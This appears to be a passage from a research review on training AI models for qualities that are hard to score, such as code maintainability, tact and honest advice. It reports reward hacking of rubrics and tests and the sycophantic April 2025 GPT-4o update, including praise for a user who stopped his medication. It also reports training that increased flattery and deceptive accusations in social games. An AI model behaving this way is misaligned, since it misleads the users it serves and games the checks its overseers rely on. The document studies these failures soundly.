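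*Rubric Curriculum RL* introduces the rubric's criteria gradually, on a schedule, and has the judge compare answers in pairs. A comparison can rank two answers that both meet every criterion, while a checklist would score them equally. Changing the rubric also gives the model less time to learn how to exploit it. Other methods stalled or collapsed within a few hundred training steps, while this one was still improving after 1,000.

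Unlike the earlier repairs, this one has evidence from people, who preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's about 70% of the time. The trained model's HealthBench score rose by 14.6% overall and by 25.4% on the physicians' consensus criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with a weighted sum had halved the score on those criteria. The two experiments used different methods, so we can't tell whether the schedule, the paired comparisons or something else made the difference. Although the schedule gives the model new criteria late in training, those criteria must already be on the list.

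### Searching for the missing criterion

Online rubric elicitation doesn't require a complete list of criteria in advance. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI* describes one form, Dynamic Rubrics, that elicits criteria adaptively. In principle, this can add a criterion for a quality the original rubric left out, but only if the model or person proposing criteria can recognise that quality.

A model can also search for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a judge model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third model revises the rubric to catch it. The process runs for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revised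 rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better answer was already known. Rubrics written directly by a model scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. The repaired rubrics reached only 72.8% when the first model wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric, so deliberate attacks seem to expose gaps that ordinary answers don't.

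However, the same Gemini model wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and made the repairs. It can easily recognise a false statement about Paris, but a tactless sentence would lead to a new criterion only if the model wrote such a sentence as an attack and then classed it as a serious defect. If the model doesn't recognise a quality, it can easily miss it at both steps.

### A grader fitted to expert work

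Expert work can reveal a missing quality even when nobody has named it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a method that Meta first announced that September. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges chose the model's section over the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 generated for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

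These rubrics were long lists of the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. They rewarded replacements that summarised the whole paper and penalised the human authors for details they had deliberately left out. The medical rubrics also rewarded inclusion, but simple padding can't explain the result here because length was limited.

Li and colleagues corrected the grader by assuming that the expert's section was better. One model generated the rubrics from a set of instructions, and another repeatedly revised those instructions to raise the expert's score relative to that of the model-written section. They used 52 sections from 13 papers, eight for fitting the instructions and five for checking them. On the five held-out papers, the expert sections scored 4.2 points below the model-written ones before the revisions and up to 2.8 points above them afterward. The revised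 rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the purpose of the section, qualities that nobody had listed beforehand.

The same procedure could also produce rubrics that reward superficial signs of human writing. Li and colleagues told the revising model to avoid these, but a wider gap on new papers isn't enough to show that the model did so. The better test is whether people prefer what a model writes after training on the rubrics.

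They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,244 sections in two rounds. Between rounds, they fitted a new set of rubrics to the model's remaining weaknesses, and they later fitted a third set only for evaluation. GPT-5.6 judged the results on a scale that set the expert sections at 10. The model's score on the third set rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 did not judge during training, but the same method produced all the rubrics, so the test was fairly favorable to the model.

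Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by saying "we've solved the AI slop problem". "Slop" means poor machine-written text. The only human evaluation was 38 blind comparisons, all made by the researchers. They preferred the trained model's writing 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on continuations of stories.

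Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance. But both tests compared the trained model with itself before training, so they support the claim that training improved its writing but don't show whether readers would rank it near the experts. The judges had also designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove.

The method worked much less well for Wikipedia articles, where the trained model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 out of 10, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge used in training. Better criteria don't help much if the judge can't tell when an answer meets them, and they found that even with the fitted rubrics, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge still preferred machine-written stories and articles to human ones.

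Fitting a grader this way also requires examples that are better than the model's work in the relevant respect. Published papers are a reasonable source for the style of an introduction. They are a worse source for honesty about uncertainty, because some of them overstate their results, and a conclusion that does so can be just as economical and well focused as one that doesn't.

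## Long-run consequences: code that passes its tests and advice judged too early

The grader in *Aligning Autoresearch* learned from expert writing, so the researchers needed good examples at the start. For some qualities, though, nobody can pick out the good examples until much later. Code that passes every test today can cause weeks of extra work next year, and advice that pleases the person who asked for it can still turn out badly. Developers can't wait that long to score outputs during training, so they have to use an early judgement instead of the result.

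### What maintainers turned down

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of AI-written code that had passed its tests. The code was written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model changes the project's code, and automated tests check whether the change fixes the problem. METR showed passing changes to maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project.

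Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They weren't told who or what had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, although they rated about 85% of them as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. The final decision evidently depends partly on the reviewer.

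METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. It counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good changes from a model as often as good changes from a person.

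The maintainers mainly rejected changes that didn't fix the reported problem, changes that broke other code, and changes that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught many failures of the first two kinds straight away, so only part of the 24 points reflects qualities that tests can't measure. The mix of reasons also varied between models. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models in the study, but its code quality was substantially worse. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the test score hardly reflected.

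An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update*, looked more closely at what tests leave out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none fit to merge as it stood. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. These faults were roughly as common in changes that had failed, so passing revealed little about the quality of the rest of the work. The staff estimated that fixing a change that had passed would take another 26 minutes, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average.

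Both studies show that tests *miss* something, in the terms used earlier. Neither compares a model before and after training, so they can't show that training on tests neglected code quality, let alone degraded it. The agents also had only one attempt. A maintainer would normally send a verbose change back with comments, and a model might well fix it. METR says it is not claiming a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

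The trend is also uncertain. Adjusted acceptance rose an estimated 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Maintainers were accepting more of the newer models' work, but it is unclear whether acceptance was rising more slowly than the test scores.

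### Costs that arrive after the tests

A test checks what a program does now. Much of the cost of software comes later, when someone has to understand the code and change it.

Suppose two versions of a shop's program both calculate sales tax correctly. The first keeps the calculation in one place, and the second repeats it in nine. The first takes three hours to write and one hour to update whenever the tax rules change. The second takes one hour to write and two hours to update. After n changes in the rules, the totals are

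3 + n hours and 1 + 2n hours

The second version takes less total time until the second change, when the two are equal. After ten changes it has taken 21 hours and the first version 13, even if nobody overlooks one of the nine copies. The tests run before any changes are made, when the second version has taken less time.

If the reward is 1 for passing the tests, the quick version and the tidy version both earn it. GRPO doesn't directly favour either, so the model keeps its existing habits. A limit on time or length would favour the quick version, though. Long tasks could favour the tidy one, because a model that builds on its own code for hours will pass more tests if that code is easy to follow.

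A trainer could use this second effect deliberately by having the model make twenty changes in a row to one program and running the tests only after the last. Some of the upkeep would then happen before the score is computed. But ordinary GRPO would give every step the same advantage, so a good early decision would get the same credit as every step after it. The reward would also cover only the kinds of change the trainer had thought of.

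The same design would test maintainability better than a single review does. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, and nobody had to build on the models' versions afterwards. A maintainer who rejects verbose code is predicting that it will be hard to maintain. The review therefore relies on maintainers' agreement in place of measured outcomes, and the 68% baseline shows that this agreement is only moderate.

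The forecast could also go out of date. METR says human standards of documentation and style might matter less when AI agents do the programming, since agents remember more, type faster and cost less. METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because such standards seem useful to anyone working on a large project. To find out, researchers would have to measure how many hours agents and people spend on later changes to code that meets these standards and to code that doesn't.

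### Progress on work that is hard to score

All the models in the March study date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since then. METR tracks this progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is evidence against the idea that training on checkable work improves only checkable work.

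The models are still weaker on the hard-to-score tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model's horizon also depends on how its work is graded. In METR's March data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. The tasks covered too narrow a range for precise estimates, but METR was confident that the tests greatly overstated the horizon.

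In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide the most detailed evidence of improvement at choosing experiments, a skill that no program can mark directly. They gave each model eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while another model, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the standard.

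The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach the same result as the expert. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results relative to the expert's doubled much more slowly, about every 14.6 months.

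This is impressive, but the problems suited the models. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that a program could score quickly, and the model could see a score after each experiment. To find out how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the model knew only that someone would score its work.

| | Multiplier, score shown | Multiplier, score hidden |
|---|---|---|
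| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score roughly halved both multipliers, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so the second column probably understates how well the models would compare with experts who couldn't see it either.

Opus 5.0 improved on Opus 4.5 eightfold when the score was shown and about ninefold when it was hidden, so progress on these four tasks did not depend on having a score to follow. In almost every run, the models built their own evaluation. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden one, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Creating a sensible measure when nobody supplies one is close to what people mean by judgement, and Opus 5.0 was better at it.

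Other parts of Claude Fable 5.1's judgement lagged behind that of the strongest human experts. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, those experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, though none of the human submissions did either.

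### Improvement through partial checks

Models quickly got better at choosing experiments, but this skill is partly checked. A program can't mark the plan, but it can mark the result, which arrives within hours. A developer who rewards models for results on long research tasks therefore also rewards good plans, without defining what a good plan is. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that laboratories may not have trained for this skill yet, and that it may instead have improved as a by-product of general ability.

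Choosing what to work on is harder to check, since a research question may take years to prove worthwhile. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research and kept 92 pairs on which their preferences were relatively clear. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

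These results could arise because partial checks matter, or simply because choosing questions is harder. TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not whether the proposals would have worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally be right.

Figures from inside OpenAI complicate the pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own coding agents speed up research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Inference code is easy to test, at least for speed and correct output, so an available check doesn't guarantee success, and the difficulty of the work also matters.

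Benchmarks may exaggerate progress because their makers prefer tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress has accelerated, but the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart give a time horizon, at an 80% success rate, 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work. But Naam estimated the longer horizon from a general index of capability and did not measure both on the same tasks. Some of the gap may also come from internal tasks that needed knowledge the agent didn't have, or that nobody could have completed.

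The evidence rules out the strongest version of the worry, that hard-to-score qualities stop improving. It doesn't show whether they improve as a side effect of training on other things or because the rewards partly check them, since leading developers seldom publish their rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may write tidier code than its predecessor because better programmers generally write tidier code, or because Anthropic had a judge model score tidiness. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training one copy of a model on tests alone and another on tests plus a judge of code quality, then asking maintainers to compare both copies' code with the base model's. If maintainers accepted more of the first copy's code than the base model's, that would suggest that training on tests alone improves a quality the tests don't measure.

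### Showing raters what happened next

In ordinary training on human feedback, raters also judge advice too early, scoring it as soon as they have read the conversation. The score depends on how the rater *expects* the advice to turn out, and the model's words influence that expectation. As a result, a false claim stated confidently can earn a high score before anyone acts on it.

In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The model advises a customer, who makes a decision. A simulator then produces a plausible result, such as the customer discovering that a product lacks the feature they wanted. The rater sees this result before scoring the conversation, and training uses that score. Liang and colleagues tried the method on an assistant in an online marketplace, a restaurant recommender and an adviser on online courses.

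The timing of the judgement can reverse what training teaches, as in this invented example. A customer asks whether some headphones will work with an old phone. The catalogue doesn't include this information, and half of such headphones work with that phone.

| Reply | Rating at once | Rating if they work | Rating if they don't | Average with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, they will work" | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
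| "I can't tell, so check before buying" | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Immediate ratings would train the model to reassure the customer, while hindsight ratings would train it to admit that it doesn't know. Hindsight ratings need to be averaged over many customers because a single outcome can mislead, since half of the customers who heard the false assurance would be happy with it.

In the experiments, training on immediate feedback produced models that raters liked but that served users badly, and RLHS reduced this problem with two standard training methods. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study, in which people achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied with the RLHS model than with one trained on immediate feedback. The training had used only simulated hindsight, so the benefit carried over from simulated raters to people. But in a shopping task, it is clear within minutes whether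 the customer got what they wanted, so these results can't show whether the method would improve advice with consequences a year away.

Liang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that hindsight can help even when the outcomes are simulated from the model's own picture of the world. Although the model is in effect supplying evidence about itself, this can work because a model may represent the facts correctly and still say something else. If the simulator represents the headphones as incompatible, the simulated customer will be disappointed, however persuasive the sales talk was.

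The benefit depends on the simulator having information that the rater lacks. In a shop, that information comes from the list of product features. If someone asks whether to leave a steady job to start a business, no such list exists, and the simulator has to invent the following year. A simulator that tends to write happy endings for bold decisions would teach the model to recommend bold decisions. The model might also learn wording that prompts a happier ending. A trainer could guard against this by giving the simulator only the customer's decision and circumstances, without the model's words, but this wouldn't correct mistaken assumptions about how new businesses usually fare.

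### Estimating a late result from early signs

Economists face the same delay when they evaluate a job-training programme, because its effect on people's careers takes years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. They start with older data that contain both, and estimate the average late outcome Y for people with each set of early measures S:

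h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

In a new experiment, they know only the early measures. They compute h for everyone and estimate the long-run effect as

average h(S) with the programme − average h(S) without it

They applied this to a job-training experiment in California and found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years.

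Unlike hindsight simulation, the method uses real outcomes, though they come from other people at an earlier time. It needs two main assumptions beyond a sound experiment. The first is that the early measures predict the late outcome in the new group as they did in the old one. The second is that the programme affects the late outcome only through the early measures, so that two people with the same early measures have the same expected late outcome whether or not they took part.

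The second assumption, known as surrogacy, can fail badly. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed them. A large trial then found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths through a different effect.

Training a model on such an index would put the assumption under much more strain. Suppose an AI adviser helps people save money, and the early measure is whether they are still following their plan after a month. In older data, 60% of those still following it reach a useful level of savings within a year, compared with 20% of the rest. A new version of the adviser raises the share still following the plan from 50% to 70%. The index predicts a gain of

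(0.7 − 0.5) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.08

or 8 percentage points. But suppose the adviser achieved this by suggesting undemanding plans, and only 40% of the people who follow these plans reach the useful level. The share who succeed is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 34%. Before the change it was 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%. The index reports a gain of 8 points when the true result is a loss of 6.

Someone designing a job-training programme might arrive at an undemanding plan by accident. Reinforcement learning is much more likely to find one, because it searches for whatever raises the score. More early measures would help, such as the amount saved in the first month as well as whether the person kept to the plan. For code, an index might combine duplication, reviewers' complaints and the time that the first follow-up change took. But if the older data came from human programmers, short, tidy-looking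 functions might predict easy maintenance only because the people who wrote them had also thought about the design.

A developer can test the index by following a random sample of users or programs until the late outcome is known, then refitting h with the new data. In the savings example, this takes a year. Meanwhile, the developer must either keep training on an index that may be wrong or leave the adviser as it is.

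## Tact: the GPT-4o update, simulated users and social games

A person's reaction to advice is the earliest sign of whether the advice was good. For a savings plan, the reaction is obviously a proxy for a later result. The two are easier to confuse when judging tact, because a tactful reply should be well received. In April 2025 OpenAI made users' reactions part of the reward for GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing the new version four days after its release.

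### What tact requires

Tact means fitting what one says, and how one says it, to a particular person's situation. It differs from politeness, warmth and flattery. Suppose a café owner uploads the business's accounts to a chatbot late one evening and asks it to say that everything will be all right. The accounts show that the café will run out of money in ten weeks.

A tactful model might say that it can't promise the owner will find a way, because the money will last about ten weeks, but that this is enough time to approach the landlord and the bank. It might then ask whether the owner wants to start tonight or in the morning. A model that was only polite would thank the owner and report the ten weeks, which is accurate but ignores the fear behind the question. One that was only warm would say that anyone would be exhausted, and leave out the ten weeks. A flattering one would say that people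 with this much courage always find a way.

The same reply could be tactless for another owner with identical accounts. An owner who has to sign a new lease at nine the next morning needs the warning first and in plain terms. If the owner has already decided to close and is dreading telling the family, advice about the landlord is no use. A judge who sees only the accounts and the reply can't tell which owner is asking. The owner knows the situation and could rate the replies instead, but might well rate the flattering one highest that evening.

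### How the update went wrong

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update produced it. OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data.

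Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the main reward gives a tactful reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while each of two new rewards gives the tactful reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If only one new reward is added, with a quarter of the total weight, the tactful reply still wins by 0.7 to 0.6. If both are added, with a quarter each, the flattering reply wins by 0.7 to 0.6, a problem that testing either change alone would not reveal.

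The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication. The reply included "I am so proud of you".

Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. The safety tests focused on harm from malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

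Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The update had good results, and OpenAI released it despite these impressions, mainly because the users in the A/B test had liked it. The company later described the decision as "the wrong call".

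The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the problem in early use, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update made the model worse than the version it replaced. The thumbs-up reward's contribution to this decline is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report a comparison with a version trained without that reward.

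### Approval and unease

OpenAI made two mistakes, one in training and one in deciding to release the model. In training, it used approval as a measure of how good a reply was. A program can count thumbs-up clicks perfectly, but a click shows only that someone liked a reply at that moment. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

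That should help when events change the person's mind. The café owner, for example, may resent the flattery in ten weeks. Showing raters the outcome before they score advice helps for the same reason. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. If a chatbot encouraged someone to break off contact with a sibling, that person might stay satisfied for years and never learn that a conversation would have settled the quarrel.

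OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a cold or careless reply will often get one. But these ratings are probably much better at detecting tactlessness that offends people than tactlessness that pleases them.

OpenAI gave quantitative measures more weight than the testers' unease when it decided to release the update. It has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

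The argument for trusting the testers more rests on one release, judged with hindsight. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had doubts about the ones that turned out well. If testers feel uneasy about half the updates, letting them block releases would stop many good ones. A developer could check how reliable testers' doubts are, even if the testers can never explain them, by recording their impressions before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

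### What has changed since

OpenAI later worked to make GPT-5 less sycophantic. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, the share of sycophantic replies in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% in replies to free users and 75% in replies to paying users. Developers can evidently reduce sycophancy once they measure it.

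The GPT-5 figures describe an older version of ChatGPT's default model, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced replacements for GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

Other irritating habits have appeared. TechRound reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as hints that the model has something surprising left to tell. A test for sycophancy would probably not detect such hints, because they don't agree with users or praise them.

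Experts told Fortune (2025) just after the withdrawal that there was no easy fix, and that fully solving the problem would require more substantial changes to how developers train models. Georgetown Law (2025) later proposed independent audits and public disclosures. OpenAI said it would let users choose among several default personalities, since one personality can't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. This adapts the tone to the user, but the same user may want bluntness about a contract and gentleness about a funeral.

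A model can also avoid sycophancy without being tactful. No test for flattery would penalize the merely polite reply to the café owner, for example. To reward the other parts of tact, researchers have looked for ways to score a reply by its effect on the particular person who receives it.

### Rewarding a simulated person's feelings

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to improve the mood of simulated users. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish. After each reply from the model being trained, DeepSeek-V3 works out how the user would feel, adjusts an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

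Because the user has a hidden wish, this is closer to tact than a rating for warmth would be. Of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants a critical analysis of what went wrong in 66, help with self-reflection in another 66, and practical advice in 58. A model that only comforted people would disappoint many of these users.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on new scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model also seemed to learn when to offer advice. It rarely gave advice at any stage of training, but its advice lowered users' scores at first and raised them later.

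Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score from explicit steps of reasoning. But nothing confirms that a real person would react as the simulated user does. The score is a model's judgment, made while playing a character, and DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing.

The standard simulator was also fairly easy to please. It could respond well to general encouragement that missed what the user wanted, and it reacted positively to 52.4% of sample replies. A stricter version, which also revealed less about its feelings, reacted positively to 33.1%. The trained model scored 79.2 with the standard simulator and 59.6 with the stricter one.

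Training with the stricter simulator produced a worse model, which scored only 44.7 even when the strict simulator did the testing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model gets too little useful feedback from such a demanding simulated user to learn what works.

A harder problem is that the reward depends on what users want to hear. In about a quarter of the training scenarios, the user wants either agreement that they are not at fault (66 scenarios) or sincere praise (57). The reward doesn't check whether the user really is blameless. The prompt also gave the model the goal of improving a friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer. The model's replies contained more and more praise as training went on.

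If the café owner were one of these simulated users, with a hidden wish for reassurance, the flattering reply would probably get the highest reward. The method therefore trains a model to recognise what a person wants, which tact requires, but does not reward it for withholding a comforting falsehood.

### Empathy without disagreement

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, measured empathy and sycophancy in the same model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 3,000 messages from people describing something emotional. For each message, the model wrote a short analysis of the person's feelings and then a reply. A judge model scored how well the analysis showed an understanding of the person, how well the reply expressed care, and whether it met the person's unspoken need.

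The main part of the reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low. For scores of 1, 1 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.7, but the harmonic mean is 0.25. A model therefore can't make up for misreading someone by sounding kind. Smaller parts of the reward discouraged very long answers and favoured clear, accurate ones, but the judge had no reference answers to check accuracy against.

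| Measure | Who or what scored it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy in 367 replies about mental health, from 1 to 5 | GPT-4o | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Non-sycophantic answers to 900 forced-choice questions | Fixed scoring rule | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly, out of 500 | Answer key | 35% | 29% |

Training improved empathy but did not reduce sycophancy. The number of non-sycophantic answers fell by only four or five, too few to count as a change. The loss on trivia is clearer. These results come from one training run on one model, and Shi and colleagues call them preliminary.

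When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on warm replies, much of the reliability the models lost came from the kind of conversation used in training, not from the tone. Earlier researchers had attributed such losses to warmth itself. To test this, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with the replies rewritten in a warm tone. The original replies reduced reliability about as much as the warm ones, or more. One model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones.

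So warmth need not make a model unreliable, but a model won't learn to disagree unless its training includes disagreement. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set in which the tone varied with the task, including firm replies to users who were wrong. Training a Llama model on this set raised its share of non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to only 9.6%, while training it on warm replies to the same requests left the share at 3.7%.

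Setting the tone by type of task is also much cruder than tact. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional topics and to avoid unnecessary warmth elsewhere. Its empathy score on the mental-health questions was 3.35, lower than the 3.67 it got when told to use no emotional language at all. The instruction to avoid unnecessary warmth apparently made the model cold even with people who needed support.

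Adding an emotional sentence, such as a plea for help, to medical questions led to the opposite mistake. A Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. Such a reply sounds concerned, but it doesn't give someone who is upset the information they wanted about a symptom.

Shi and colleagues found that human raters used a 1-to-5 empathy scale very differently but generally agreed on which of two replies was more empathetic. GPT-4o matched their comparisons 78% of the time, while an older automatic measure of warmth matched only 31%. But the empathetic and unempathetic replies in each pair had similar factual content, so the comparisons don't show whether people would recognise when an unwelcome fact mattered more than a kind tone.

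### Winning by talking

Social games offer a reward that depends on conversation but needs no judge, because the rules determine who wins. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves hide among four villagers, who discuss their suspicions and vote to remove a player. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes on three such games. They first trained the models to imitate the moves of winning players, then used GRPO with a reward for winning.

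The 4-billion-parameter model won 57% of its games against a larger model after the imitation stage and 81% after GRPO. On three games it had not practised, its win rate rose from 40% to 54%.

Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, then judged the players' social behaviour using the SOTOPIA-EVAL framework, and no people rated the games. The judge scored how far each player achieved its goals (0 to 10), how it affected its relationships with others (−5 to 5), and how believable it was, meaning whether it behaved naturally and in character (0 to 10). Across the three model sizes, GRPO raised the goal score by 0.4 to 0.8 points and also raised the relationship score, but it lowered believability by 0.8 to 1.6 points.

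He and colleagues traced the lower believability mainly to players copying each other. In one game of Werewolves, a villager said it was suspicious that two players "are pushing for Shirley to be targeted." The other three villagers repeated the sentence word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf and won. Copying helps a team agree on a vote, and the reward didn't depend on whether the players sounded human.

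The effect was partly temporary. In the main run of the 4-billion-parameter model, a different judge, GPT-6-Luna, gave believability scores of 6.5 before GRPO, 5.5 after 120 updates and 6.5 after 240. The share of speeches that nearly duplicated an earlier one rose from 19% to 52%, then fell to 24%. But in ten further runs with a lighter version of the training, copying was still near its peak at the end, and believability on unfamiliar games had fallen from 6.01 to 5.16.

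Even in the main run, the model's speech did not fully recover. By 240 updates, the share of its speeches that reused a template from another round of the same game had risen from 9% to 18%. A person who talked to the model every day would notice phrases that recur across games, but a judge who reads one game at a time can't, so the final believability score may be too high. The extra training also reduced the model's win rate on unfamiliar games from 54% to 45%.

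Winning these games sometimes requires deception, so the reward doesn't favour tact in general. When the model played the hidden side, white lies such as false praise or pretended agreement fell from 10% of its speeches to 3%, while accusations against players it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. These figures come from a third judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

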